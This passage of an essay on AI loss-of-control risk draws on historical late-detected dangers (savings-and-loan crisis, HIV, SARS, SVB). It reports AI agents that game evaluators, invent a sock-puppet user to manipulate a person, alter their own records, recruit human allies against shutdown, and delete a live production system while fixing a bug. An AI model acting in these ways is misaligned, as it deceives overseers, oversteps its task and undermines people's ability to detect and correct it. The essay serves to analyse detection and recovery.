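AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Christiano says that systems already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He also describes an AI agent that invented a second user to persuade a human to accept its request (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Experience with viruses or greenhouse gases does not prepare people for this behaviour. Fraud investigators and bank examiners have more relevant experience, but it is with people.

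Christiano also expects that a powerful AI system could recruit human allies. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. A danger can have allies without being intelligent. Members of Congress, for example, helped the savings and loans fight off tighter regulation. In both situations, officials could have good evidence and still be unable to act on it.

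The incentive not to disclose a known problem carries over more directly. In the early 1980s, officials who admitted the thrifts' losses would have had to find money to cover them. AI developers who report alarming behaviour in their models may have to delay a product while competitors continue. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have a reason to play down such evidence even to themselves.

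The pressure to stay silent still seems weaker for AI companies than it was for banks. SVB closed less than 48 hours after announcing a loss, while Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents within a week of finding them and stayed in business. But Google decided not to publish its incidents, so voluntary disclosure is unreliable.

### Logs and stored blood

AI logs resemble the frozen blood from the hepatitis B studies because people kept both without knowing everything the material would later show. But logs are much quicker to search. HIV researchers waited years for a test, while Anthropic found its first three incidents in about a day.

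A blood sample can reveal an infection only if somebody keeps it long enough, and the same is true of an AI company's logs. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, it would probably have missed its fourth incident, which was about seven months old. A company therefore needs to keep its logs for longer than the longest detection delay it expects, though it cannot yet know how long that is.

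The virus could not alter the samples either. METR found that OpenAI's agents had altered a small share of their own records, so developers should store logs where their models cannot change them. Logs also cover only the systems that somebody records. *Signals in the Noise* warns that the opportunity for outside detection may be closing as agents move from cloud services to their owners' computers.

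### Reversal and rescue

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use a definition under which loss of control is irreversible. The practical question is how often people can reverse the events that might lead to it.

So far, people have usually been able to recover from AI failures. In December 2025, an AI agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix and decided to delete and rebuild the live system. The service was down for 13 hours before it came back, according to *Signals in the Noise*. After the kind of takeover Christiano describes, anyone trying to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. Recovery from the outage is not evidence that people could recover from such a takeover.

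Sunlight restores the ozone layer, but no natural process would restore human control over AI. People would have to regain it themselves, using means they had kept, such as staff who know how to run essential services without AI and access to the data centres.

Failed banks could get help from outside. The government guaranteed SVB's deposits, and its own finances did not depend on SVB. Similarly, if one company lost control of one model, a cloud provider could cut off the computers running it, and other companies could help trace what the model had done. But if the cloud providers, the companies and the government all relied on the same model, the loss of control would affect all of them. Gruetzemacher notes that there is extensive work on prevention but very little research on what to do after an AI system begins operating outside human control.

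### Dangers that people caught in time

The seven cases are a biased sample because they are well known for problems that people noticed late. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the risks of superintelligent AI, goes further by choosing historical precedents specifically because they caused serious harm. This method includes the Norman conquest of England in 1066 but excludes the Norwegian invasion that the English defeated less than three weeks earlier.

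The bias matters most for estimates of probability. Suppose people recognised 20 disasters late. If another 20 dangers went unnoticed for just as long but came to nothing, late recognition led to disaster half the time. If 380 such dangers came to nothing, it led to disaster only 5% of the time. A list of the 20 disasters would be the same in both cases.

SARS is the most useful case to add because it did not become a pandemic despite a long detection lag and deliberate concealment. The first known patients fell ill in southern China in November 2002, but the World Health Organization did not issue a global alert until March 2003, and Chinese officials hid the size of the outbreak in Beijing until April. Health authorities still contained the disease by July, after about 8,100 people had caught it and 774 had died. Finding and isolating the sick was enough because patients were most infectious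 a week or more after symptoms began.

Finance has similar examples. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to failure after borrowing more than $100 billion against less than $5 billion of its own money. Its lenders had not understood how much it owed in total. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought them together, and 14 firms put in about $3.6 billion before the fund could default. Most of the American banks that suffered runs in March 2023 also survived.

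A fair sample would also include false alarms. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a strain of swine flu that never caused a pandemic. Anyone who studies only disasters will underestimate the downsides of acting on every warning.

The seven cases therefore cannot show how likely people are to notice an AI loss of control too late. They are better evidence about what makes late discovery dangerous, because some of them contain internal comparisons. For example, the mutual savings banks, which were under tighter restrictions, cost far less to resolve than the thrifts. SARS and COVID-19 were caused by related viruses, and the difference that mattered most for containment was whether people could identify the sick before they infected others. For AI, the corresponding difference is whether a system misbehaves visibly before it can do serious harm or only afterwards.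 The 2026 incidents were of the first kind, but people were more likely to find incidents of that kind.
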